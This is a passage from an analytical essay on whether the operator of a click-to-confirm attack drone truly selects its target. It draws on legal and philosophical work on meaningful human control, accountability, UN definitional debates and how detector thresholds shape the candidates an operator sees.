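Sharkey's example of the countdown level is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. An attack drone would reach this level if its software locked onto a target box by itself and the operator had a few seconds to cancel. The Israeli Harpy goes further, because nobody confirms its targets. Crews launch it into an area where it looks for radar signals, compares them with a stored library, and dives on a match.

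The same drone can move up and down the ladder during one flight. Over a column, its operator sees six boxes and chooses from a list. Ten minutes later, over a nearly empty road, the operator sees one box and approves or declines it, using the same software and the same click. A single box may mean that the detector found only one truck, or that it found several and displayed the best. In the second case, the software has made the choice Sharkey objects to. The number of boxes on the screen is therefore a poor guide to how much the software has selected, unless the operator can see what else was on the road and can mark something the software passed over.

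### Noticing, classifying and ranking

This view treats selecting as a series of steps. Someone or something has to notice an object, work out what it is, and compare it with other objects before anyone can commit to attacking it, and each step rules out possibilities. If software does the noticing and classifying, and perhaps the ranking, it has shaped the result even though a person confirms the target.

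In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a law professor at the University of Exeter, describes selection as a series of steps. Selecting means choosing between alternatives, so it requires a pool of candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, political leaders approve the kinds of target that officers may consider. Analysts then find and describe particular targets, reviewers check that they are lawful military targets, commanders rank them, and the crew checks before firing that it has the right object. Sari notes that the pool shrinks at every stage and that automation may leave the operator with only confirmation. On a click-to-confirm drone, the last stages take place on one screen within a few seconds.

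The critics can also cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war. In 2015 it defined selecting a target to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. By that definition the detector on an Azov drone does most of the selecting. But the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets *without human intervention*. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* points out that the Pentagon's definition includes the same condition. The operator's click is a human intervention, so the Red Cross definition doesn't support calling the drone an autonomous weapon.

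Counting every stage as selection raises a difficulty, because people did many of the earlier stages too. Engineers decided which classes the detector would recognise, other people labelled its training pictures, and a commander chose the road. Sari concludes that even a fully autonomous weapon doesn't automate selection completely, since people set the target profile beforehand. If selection is the whole process, neither the software nor the operator selected the truck. Each did part of the selecting, along with many other people.

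The law of war also uses the word more narrowly. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, refers to selecting among objectives already known to be military. The International Criminal Court has described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". In that sense, selecting is the final commitment to a target, and on a click-to-confirm drone only the operator makes it. The critics are right that noticing and ranking targets influences the outcome, but their argument is weaker when they treat that influence as the choice itself.

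How much the machine's influence matters also depends on what the operator can check. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, worry that systems which nominate targets let people offload "the morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets". One of their examples is Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people as suspected threats from phone records, social media connections and changes of address. They think software that only guides a drone over the last stretch, such as The Fourth Law's module, mainly raises questions of reliability and mistakes. A click-to-confirm drone both nominates and guides, so it raises both worries. But an officer looking at a Lavender score can't see what it is based on, whereas the drone operator can see the truck on the screen. The objection to nominating systems is therefore weaker when the picture is good, but it mostly holds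 when the truck is a smudge a kilometre away.

### Would the operator have struck it without the box?

One way to measure the software's share in a particular strike is to ask whether the operator would have hit that object without the software's box. If so, the box only saved time; otherwise, the strike on that object depended on it.

Suppose a truck is parked under trees. One operator has already spotted it and is moving the cursor when the box appears. A second missed it, but the box draws their eye, and they look for five seconds, make out a rocket launcher on the back, and click. A third sees a box around a grey patch and clicks because the software is usually right. Asking whether the operator would have struck the truck without the box groups the second and third together, since neither would have, even though only the second judged the target. For the second operator, the box did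 no more than a human spotter does by pointing out where to look, so a "no" to this question can overstate the software's share in the selection.

A "yes" can also mislead. An operator who would have hit any truck on that road may click without looking and still pass the test. The test also covers only the object that the drone hit. Without boxes, the operator might have searched longer and attacked a command vehicle farther up the road.

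A better question, from Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment independently. If so, they call the arrangement complementary, as when a judge weighs a computer's risk score alongside their own reading of the case. If not, they call it hybrid, as when a surgeon uses an augmented-reality display to see tissue boundaries that would otherwise be invisible. The operator who made out the launcher is in a complementary arrangement. The one who clicked on the grey patch is in a hybrid one, because they could not have known a truck was there without the detector. Baum and Laux treat the difference as one of degree, which seems right for a picture that sharpens as the drone gets closer.

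They also describe a hospital doctor whose idea of a patient in danger has gradually come to resemble a warning system's predictions, and who uses that idea even when overruling the system. Something similar could happen to a pilot after a year of flying with target boxes. The pilot may sincerely say "I would have hit that truck anyway", but may have learned from the detector which trucks to notice.

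Nobody can observe what an operator would have done if a strike had gone differently. Researchers can show the same footage to some crews with boxes and to others without, then compare their choices. That measures the average effect of the boxes but cannot show whether a box changed a particular operator's choice.

### Part of the decision, or able to correct it

Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote their paper mainly to clarify the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", which people often use without meaning much. They define both by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, as when their approval is required. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person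 can prevent or change them, as when they have a set time to veto. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. They think older scales of automation hid the break between the two roles by presenting them as neighbouring steps.

The attack plainly cannot go ahead without the operator's confirm click, so the operator is part of the decision. This is close to the test in the American directive, and it favours the view that the operator selects the target.

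But Baum and Laux add that requiring approval guarantees little. By their definition, someone who has to click "approve" every time is still in the loop even if they do so without real judgment, but Baum and Laux deny that such a person is overseeing anything. A well-prepared supervisor who can only step in may protect people better than someone who approves without thinking. Sharkey and the Pentagon could both accept this and still disagree, because a person's approval can be necessary to a strike without that person having judged it.

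The answer also depends on which process within the drone strike one means. The drone can't attack a truck until the operator clicks, so the operator is in the loop for the attack. The detector draws its boxes whether or not the operator does anything, and an operator who can neither remove a box nor mark an unboxed object has no control over the candidate set during the flight. In the dive, the operator may be able to make corrections while the link lasts, but not after that. An army can truthfully say that there is a human in the loop when this is true for perhaps one second of the flight.

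Baum and Laux add that a person who is part of a process is badly placed to oversee it because they have lost some critical distance. They suggest having someone else monitor the overall pattern. In a drone unit, that might be an officer who reviews how often operators refuse a box, which can't be determined from Azov's published videos.

### How air-defence crews lost their part

Armies have already faced a similar situation with air-defence systems, which track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. At least 89 militaries use them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 such systems and looks closely at four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. The cases include Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

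As armed forces handed more tasks to the machines, operators went from actively controlling them to passively supervising them. Bode and Watts say this left people in "minimal but impossibly complex roles", with little to do most of the time and then seconds to judge whether the machine was right. The change was gradual. Experts knew about the problem and some crews changed their tactics, but there was no general rethink. Bode and Watts argue that a reduced human role came to seem appropriate, and that this unspoken norm undermines diplomats' efforts to agree on a higher standard.

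The same steps are visible in drones. Each stage on The Fourth Law's road map, from terminal guidance to automatic targeting, addresses a real problem, such as jamming or tired crews, so the operator's role could shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

The comparison is limited because an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile may die if it hesitates, while a drone operator who declines to strike a truck they are unsure about usually loses a drone or an opportunity. Bode and Watts also chose their close studies from among disasters, so the studies are good evidence of how human control fails but not of how often it does. Their claim about a norm is an interpretation of what armies do, since no army has written the norm down.

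They say an operator needs three things for meaningful control: an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, an adequate grasp of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's choice. They add that the operator should be able to call off the attack. An operator could routinely confirm boxes without meeting any of these conditions.

### Judgment, control and the law

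Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made a related complaint in their review of the 2023 American directive. They objected that it doesn't settle who decides which level of human judgment is "appropriate", and that it dropped several of the earlier version's references to "control". A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that keeping only "judgment" was cleaner.

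Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. It was writing about the directive as a whole, not target boxes, but the phrase fits the dispute over the click well. The physical act is not in dispute, but critics doubt that there is always a judgment behind it. Human Rights Watch wants laws that ban weapons which select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people.

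The Red Cross takes a stricter view in a 2026 position paper, holding that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and that this decision "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It concludes that users of autonomous weapons must be satisfied at launch that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.

Sari criticises this in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the Exeter paper. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the particular thing they attack is a military target, but at launch there is no particular thing to verify yet. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish whether a sensor has found a launcher or a civilian van. The weapon could return control to a person once it has found something, but Sari calls this self-defeating because it slows the attack. Click-to-confirm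 drones return control in almost exactly this way, and Azov evidently finds the delay tolerable while the radio link lasts.

A click therefore makes it possible for a person to verify the target at the right moment. If the Red Cross is right, compliance also requires the operator to decide that the object in the box is a lawful target, and accepting the detector's label of "truck" is not enough to do that.

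### The word "select" in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby-traps. A group of government experts has been drafting a description of the weapons a new agreement might cover. The June 2026 draft describes them as combinations of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. Delegates worked on a newer wording at the group's last session, which opened on 31 August. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" and was still considering a phrase about components that "operate together to identify, select, and engage".

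The drafts use "select" without defining it, and the experts have argued mainly about the verb next to it, "identify". The chair removed "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Several governments objected that these are separate phases of targeting, and the word returned in December 2025 in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The contents of that text remain provisional until governments agree on everything.

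The change matters for a click-to-confirm drone because, if selecting includes identifying, the detector does part of the selecting, as the critics say. If the two are separate, the detector identifies and the operator selects. The draft now lists the verbs separately and joins them with "and", so a weapon is covered only if it does all three by itself. The June text also leaves out any system for which the people carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets", as an operator does by clicking on one truck. Another United Nations transcript shows that Nigeria supported the chair's proposal to write "specific group", which would bring the text closer to the American glossary.

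Sari would go back to the May 2025 version of the definition, with "select" covering identification. One reason is that governments could otherwise take a weapon out of the definition by giving a person a token part in one of the functions, such as an unthinking click. But Sari would also keep the exception for attackers who determine the specific target, and an unthinking click might still qualify for that exception.

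The general definition in S.4697, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, uses a different conjunction. It covers a weapon that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Read literally, the "or" would include a drone that finds trucks by itself and then waits for an operator to click.

The experts' text went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. The 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. Until governments agree on firmer rules, each army can decide whether a confirmed box counts as its operator's selection.

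## The view that it depends on tracking and tracing

Two operators each click on a box that software has drawn around a truck near Dobropillia. One has studied the picture for ten seconds and would have refused if the truck had turned out to be an ambulance. The other clicks on whatever the software boxes. The American directive would treat the two strikes alike. So would critics who measure how far the software narrowed the choice, because it offered both operators the same candidates.

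On the third view, the difference between these operators matters most. Whether a click counts as a human choice depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different, and on whether somebody understood the system well enough to answer for it. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) state these conditions most fully in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote about autonomous weapons in general, so applying their account to a click takes some extrapolation.

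Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to Liu and Xu (2025) in *Human-controllable AI*, and diplomats soon took it up at the UN. It means roughly that people, not only machines, must stay in control of the use of force and answerable for it. Liu and Xu note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to supply one, and they first said that a person's presence is not enough. They quote an earlier paper's example of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", which is close to what an operator who accepts every box is doing.

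### Responsibility for ordinary actions

Their account adapts a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza were addressing an old worry about free will, that if brain chemistry and upbringing cause what people do, it is unclear how anyone can deserve blame. They replied that people can be responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, meaning that the action comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

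A process responds to reasons if, across a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to act differently when there was a strong reason to. On a quiet day, someone with agoraphobia looks like anyone else who has stayed at home, but if a person in the street called for help, someone with agoraphobia might see the need and still be unable to go out.

A process is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. This means they see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly react to them for it, and they have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knew what they were relying on. Someone brainwashed into a decision does not own it in this sense.

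Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory by counting machines as part of the process. When a commander acts through an operator, a screen, a detector and a drone, the whole arrangement must respond to reasons (the tracking condition), and somebody must take responsibility for it (the tracing condition). A weapon must meet both conditions to be under meaningful human control.

### Tracking

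A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, rain stops a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer won. A viewer takes it for the live match, concludes that Federer has won and switches off. Federer then wins the real match. The viewer's belief is true only by luck, because they would have held it even if Federer had lost.

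Suppose the relevant fact is whether children are near a target. The system has to detect children when they are there and not when they aren't, and the attack has to change accordingly. A weapon that detected the children and struck anyway would fail the condition. So would a weapon whose crew had strict orders to spare children but no way of seeing them.

A detector can't meet this condition by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, apparently without error, until it emerged that it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A far better military detector may still fall short, because what makes a truck a lawful target is often not visible in the image. A truck full of shells looks the same from the air as one full of flour, so the software draws the same box around both.

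Tracking therefore has to come from another part of the system. The operator can supply it by looking at the object in the box, adding what they know about the place, and refusing to click if something is wrong. A commander can supply some of it by limiting where and when the drone flies, so that it can reach very little that it would be wrong to hit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

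### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person, anywhere from design to use, who understood, or was in a position to understand, both the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not have been in control when the harm occurred. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash but is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving.

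For a drone that proposes targets, the condition requires that someone, from developer to commander, knew the detector's limits. Knowledge spread among several people may not be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. In a drone unit, the developers might know that their software draws boxes around civilian minivans, while the commander might believe that it marks only enemy vehicles. Nobody would then meet the condition, even though everyone had acted in good faith.

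People who use a system also have a duty to find out beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do. An airline pilot should check this before relying on a collision-avoidance system, and its designers should make the check possible. Drone crews probably do not always get this chance. The day or less of training that CSIS describes may be enough to learn how to lock onto a target, but it is hardly enough to learn when the detector is likely to be wrong, though units may receive fuller briefings that are not public.

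### Four clicks

Applied to particular strikes, the conditions often come apart.

| Strike | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator finds a tank, then clicks the box already on it | Holds through the operator | Holds if the operator understands the lock |
| The operator strikes a van because the software boxed it | Fails, unless limits on the area make up for it | Holds only if someone knew what a box on a van was worth |
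| The box is on a soldier who is surrendering | Holds only if the operator can see the surrender and would then refuse | Can hold even when tracking fails |
| The link drops after the click and a civilian walks up | Fails once the link is gone, unless the risk was very small | Holds if whoever approved the strike knew the drone would fly on |

An operator searching a tree line sees a tank and recognises it as Russian. By the time the cursor reaches it, the software has drawn a box, so the operator clicks the box. If the tank had been Ukrainian, the operator would have left it alone, with or without a box. The detector's error rate hardly matters, because the operator didn't rely on the detector to find or identify the tank. The operator does need to understand the lock, including that the drone will keep going if the link fails.

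Suppose a box appears around a van, and the operator clicks because the box is there. Some detectors also recognise civilian minivans, so the box is poor evidence that the van is military. If the van had belonged to a plumber, the software would have drawn the same box and the operator would have clicked on it. The operator's choice therefore does not track whether the van is military, even if it turns out to be full of ammunition, for the same reason that the television viewer did not know who had won.

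A commander could fix this by sending the drone only to a road that reconnaissance crews have watched for days and that civilians no longer use. The operator would give the click no more thought than before, but the strike would now respond to the commander's reasons, provided that somebody would notice if civilian traffic returned. The tracing condition would also be met if the commander had set the limit because they knew that the software draws boxes around vans of every kind.

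The law of war forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered, but the box around a soldier with raised hands may look just like the box around a soldier with a rifle. Even software that recognised raised hands would be responding to a posture rather than to the surrender itself. Limiting the area of attack doesn't help much, because soldiers can surrender anywhere. So tracking depends almost entirely on the operator, who has to be able to see the surrender in the time and on the picture available, and has to be willing to stop.

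If the picture is too poor to show raised hands, tracking fails for every soldier the drone attacks at that distance, even those still fighting, because the operator would have confirmed the target whether or not the soldier was surrendering. A commander who knew this and sent the drone anyway would satisfy the tracing condition. Investigators would then know whom to hold responsible, but the strike would still not have been under meaningful human control.

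An operator carefully identifies a military truck and clicks to confirm it. A jammer then cuts the link, and a civilian walks up to the truck. The operator would call off the strike but can't. Strictly, tracking has failed, because the drone's course now depends only on where the truck is. But tracking also fails for an artillery shell in flight, and few people would say that gunners never control their shells.

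Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this by requiring that a system respond in a sufficient number of circumstances, with a threshold that depends on its purpose. A dive of a few seconds onto an empty road would probably meet the threshold, but a long dive toward a village market would not. Tracing is easier to settle. As with the drunk driver, responsibility goes back to an earlier moment, when the operator clicked knowing that the drone might fly on without a link. If nobody had told the operator this, responsibility goes further back, to the people who should have.

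### Blaming the last person to click

Someone will always have clicked before a bad strike, but that may not prove that the tracing condition holds. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the blame placed on the nearest human operator protects the system's reputation.

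One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer its level from the level in another tank, and this misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

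Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft failed to recover from a stall. American regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying software does. In Elish's view, designers have divided control of aircraft between people and software without dividing responsibility to match.

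Elish's closest parallel to click-to-confirm is Tesla's 2015 proposal that a car driving itself would change lanes only after the driver approved the move by clicking the turn signal. The driver would have remained responsible for a manoeuvre the car had worked out.

If the operator in the van case killed a family, the Ukrainian defence ministry's assurance that a human makes the final decision would direct blame at the operator. It would direct blame away from the developers whose software boxes civilian vans and the commander who sent the drone to a road that civilians used. The blame could then fall on the wrong people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing not only to find a culprit but also to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm.

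Elish's evidence is limited to a handful of famous accidents, and the article deals with public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, not legal liability. Elish also describes a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its technicians couldn't see. The public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

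Elish expects people to become crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident, and few drone strikes get that kind of attention. After most strikes, the likelier danger may be that nobody takes any blame.

### Whose reasons count

One objection is that the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system must respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this, and say that a system can be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently tracks those of others in the chain, such as designers, policymakers or commanders. Commanders could therefore meet both conditions while the operator does little. On the road that civilians no longer use, for example, the operator could confirm every box by reflex and the strikes might still meet both conditions.

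A weapon with no operator might also meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Some scholars insist that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. The legal scholar Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control doesn't have to be close to the attack in space or time. But they doubt that today's commanders understand such weapons well enough, and they list what a general would have to consider, including the crew's training and the chance that the enemy could tamper with the software.

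Their account therefore addresses a slightly different question from the Pentagon's. It can show that people controlled a strike without showing that the operator selected the target. To show that the operator selected it, one has to add that the tracking must happen through the operator. The addition seems fair, because selecting a thing normally means choosing it for some reason, and an operator who would have clicked on any box had no reason for choosing this one. By that standard, the operator selected the tank. On the closed road, the commander may have controlled the strike on the van, but the operator selected the van only in the formal sense that the strike would not have happened without the click.

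Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that both conditions hold, because the weapon did what the commander wanted. An operator who sees a soldier's raised hands and clicks anyway would presumably meet both conditions too. They say control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

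*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter reading, on which a system must track the reasons that really count for or against an action, not whatever moves the person in charge. On this reading, the strike on the surrendering soldier fails the tracking condition, as most people would expect. But if such reasons are the same for everybody, tracking them no longer shows which person was in control, so tracking alone can't establish who is responsible. That seems acceptable, since the tracing condition is meant to establish responsibility.

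### Making the conditions testable

The conditions are hard to measure because tracking concerns what an operator would have done, which nobody can observe. An army could put ambulances and surrendering soldiers into training footage and count refusals, but that would show only how a crew usually behaves.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, tried in *Meaningful human control* (2021) to turn the conditions into four properties that engineers can build and inspect. They illustrated the properties with self-driving cars and hiring software, but each has a fairly clear equivalent in a drone unit.

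The system should have an explicit domain that covers where people *ought* to use it as well as where it can work. For a drone, the domain might be a stretch of road, a period of hours and a list of vehicle types. Engineers can enforce some of these limits with geofencing, which keeps a machine inside a boundary on the map. The moral limits are harder to enforce, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that these limits will stay blurred at the edges.

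People and software should also have compatible representations of the situation and of each other's limits. These are not compatible if a box means "this looks like a truck" and the operator reads it as "this is an enemy truck". The purple "pre-recognized" marks in the Azov videos would be a problem if crews were as unsure of their meaning as outside viewers are.

People should have the authority their responsibility requires and the ability to use that authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. An operator is in much the same position if they have the right to refuse any box but the picture is too blurred to give them grounds for refusing.

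Finally, the system's actions and people's decisions should be linked in both directions. Whoever makes a decision with moral weight should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. For a drone, meeting this requirement would mean recording who chose the area, which version of the detector was running, and whether the box appeared before the operator moved the cursor. Such records would show who decided what and make it harder to put all the blame on the operator.

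Tracking and tracing do not give a yes-or-no answer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that judging whether a system stays within its moral limits is "not a binary check" and depends on the people, the machine and the setting. The lack of a clear answer is awkward for a military that has to decide whether a weapon needs extra review, though the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment is no more exact.

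In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues tried to measure some of these properties in a driving simulator. Twenty-four drivers overtook traffic on a country road while software helped to steer. In every automated run, the software steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to notice and correct it. After each run, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, responsible and understood by the car.

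The researchers predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and found one of them. The more the drivers and the software pulled the wheel in opposite directions, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. Contrary to the prediction, drivers tended to feel more in control on runs where they had reacted more slowly to the failure. The steering software never adapted to individual drivers, so a feeling that it understood them could reflect only how well its settings happened to suit them.

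This was a small study of people aged 23 to 36 from one university community, and it used a single question for most of the things it measured. George and colleagues present it as a first trial of a method. Still, it gives good reason not to rely on drone operators' own reports that they felt in control. Behaviour was easier to measure, and drivers who steered together with the software throughout reacted sooner to the failure than drivers who took over only when they saw a need.

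### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that armies should abandon control as the standard. They define control as a person directly overseeing a machine and being able to intervene. Enemy jamming can make that impossible, and waiting for a person loses the speed that made the machine worth having. They note that the UN expert group has already moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

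They propose to borrow from mission command, in which a commander sets an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. The subordinate could be a machine. Accountability would rest on the whole unit's rules, training and chain of command, not on one person's ability to step in. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier paper by Devitt (2023), who suggested that commanders give instructions to weapons in advance, much as patients write directives about their future medical care.

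In their fictional example, a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital and tells it to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander approves it once the message arrives.

The idea suits a drone that has lost its link, because the human decides before launch, when jamming can't interfere. A commander who orders attacks only on armoured vehicles, only on one road and only until noon has made real choices. But the rescue is an easy case, because the soldier was still alive and the commander could approve the detour afterwards. Nobody can usefully approve or forbid a strike on a civilian after it has happened.

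Hepworth and colleagues also argue that worries about an accountability gap are misplaced, since a chain of human decisions always leads up to a weapon's use. That means there are people to question, but the tracing condition can still fail, because it may be that none of them understood what the detector would do.

Under meaningful human command, a commander could require an operator's click as one of several limits, or leave it out. Without the click, the drone would count as autonomous under the American glossary, since the commander's order names only a class of target. The commander would also have to trust the software with instructions much harder to follow than a time limit, such as sparing anyone who surrenders. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet defined what it would mean for a machine to understand a commander's intent, or found a way to measure such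 understanding.

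## Whether the detector's candidate set limits what the operator can choose

The operator of a click-to-confirm drone can refuse every box on the screen but may not be able to add one. The software drops possible targets at several points before the operator clicks, and the screen doesn't show where it dropped them.

Some of the objects missing from the candidate set are targets the operator might have preferred. Others, such as a bus behind a truck, are reasons not to strike.

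### From picture to boxes

A detector can find only the classes of object that its developers chose before training it. Each box it draws has a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A high score means a close match with the training pictures, which is not the same as a high probability of being right. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns trainees that an output of 87 from software that reads mammograms does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

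The software then applies a threshold and displays only the boxes that score above it. Makers of drone software rarely publish their thresholds, but some medical thresholds are public. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial mammography system that marks a region only if it scores at least 10 out of 100. A region that scores 9 therefore looks the same on the screen as one the software rated entirely healthy.

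Lowering the threshold lets through more real targets but also more mistakes. Engineers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of real targets in view that the detector boxes, and precision, the share of its boxes that are on real targets. Some papers instead report the share of targets missed and the share of detections that are false, which are one minus recall and one minus precision. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a benchmark of software that spots drones in heat-camera pictures, does this. It also scores detectors separately for objects of different sizes, whereas a single recall figure averages over objects of all sizes and distances.

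Suppose that, besides the six boxed trucks, there are two more trucks under the trees along the road near Dobropillia, and a roadside dugout that officers are using as a command post. The detector can't propose the dugout, however clearly it shows, because the class list has no entry for dugouts. One of the two trucks is under a net and doesn't look enough like any training picture to get a box. The other gets a box, but its score falls just below the threshold, so the box isn't displayed. The operator sees boxes on six of the nine possible targets, and the other three all look like ground without a box.

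Distance also removes targets from the candidate set. The ZIR kit recognises targets from 150 to 800 metres away, depending on their type, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones*. At 500 metres, the screen could therefore show a box on one kind of target and none on another kind beside it.

The detector checks every frame of video, so it may box a truck a second after missing it. But a net that hides a truck in one frame will probably hide it in the next, and if the enemy has put the same nets over a whole battery of guns, the detector may miss them all.

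In one of the few published recall figures, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment in the video streams of Vezha, part of the army's DELTA combat system, and takes 2.2 seconds to find each piece. Avengers analyses surveillance video for people at screens and does not run on an attack drone, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a drone might manage. Detection is probably harder on a drone, because the software must run on a small, cheap chip. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies deliberately train small models on small datasets for this reason.

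At a 70% detection rate, Avengers leaves three pieces of equipment in ten without a box. The ministry does not say how many things Avengers boxes by mistake. Without that number the 70% is hard to judge, because any detector can reach a high recall if its makers lower the threshold until it boxes nearly everything.

### What the class list leaves out

ZIR's software recognises infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. Militarnyi, which interviewed the developer, calls these enemy targets, but the categories don't indicate which side an object belongs to.

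The list has no civilian class either, so the software can't identify anything as an ambulance or a farmer. It may label an ambulance as a minivan and a farmer as infantry, or leave either one unmarked. An object without a box may therefore be harmless, of a kind that isn't on the list, or a tank that the detector missed.

Developers could draw up the list differently, but every version has drawbacks. The ministry's examples of what its training frames show are tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. A detector with only those classes would not box civilian cars, but it would also miss soldiers travelling in an ordinary van. A detector using ZIR's list would box the soldiers' van, but also every baker's van on the same road. With either list, the developers decide before take-off whether a van can be a candidate. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim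 that much of the selecting happens before the operator confirms a target, but it is not evidence that the machine does the selecting.

### The same detector on an empty road and a busy one

A detector's precision depends on where it is used as well as on how good it is. Suppose a detector boxes 70% of the military vehicles in view and mistakenly boxes 5% of the other vehicles. An army flies it over a populated area, where 100 of the 2,000 vehicles in view are military, and over an area near the front, where 1,800 of 2,000 are.

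| | Populated area | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 1,800 |
| Other vehicles | 1,900 | 200 |
| Military vehicles with a box | 70 | 1,260 |
| Other vehicles with a box | 95 | 10 |
| Military vehicles without a box | 30 | 540 |
| Precision | 42% | 99% |

Near the front, an operator who clicked on a box at random would hit a military vehicle 99 times in 100. In the populated area, the same click would hit something else more than half the time. The same software makes mistakes at the same rate in both places, but the populated area has far more civilian vehicles that it can mistake for military ones.

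The general formula is

precision = (r × s) / (r × s + f × (1 − s)),

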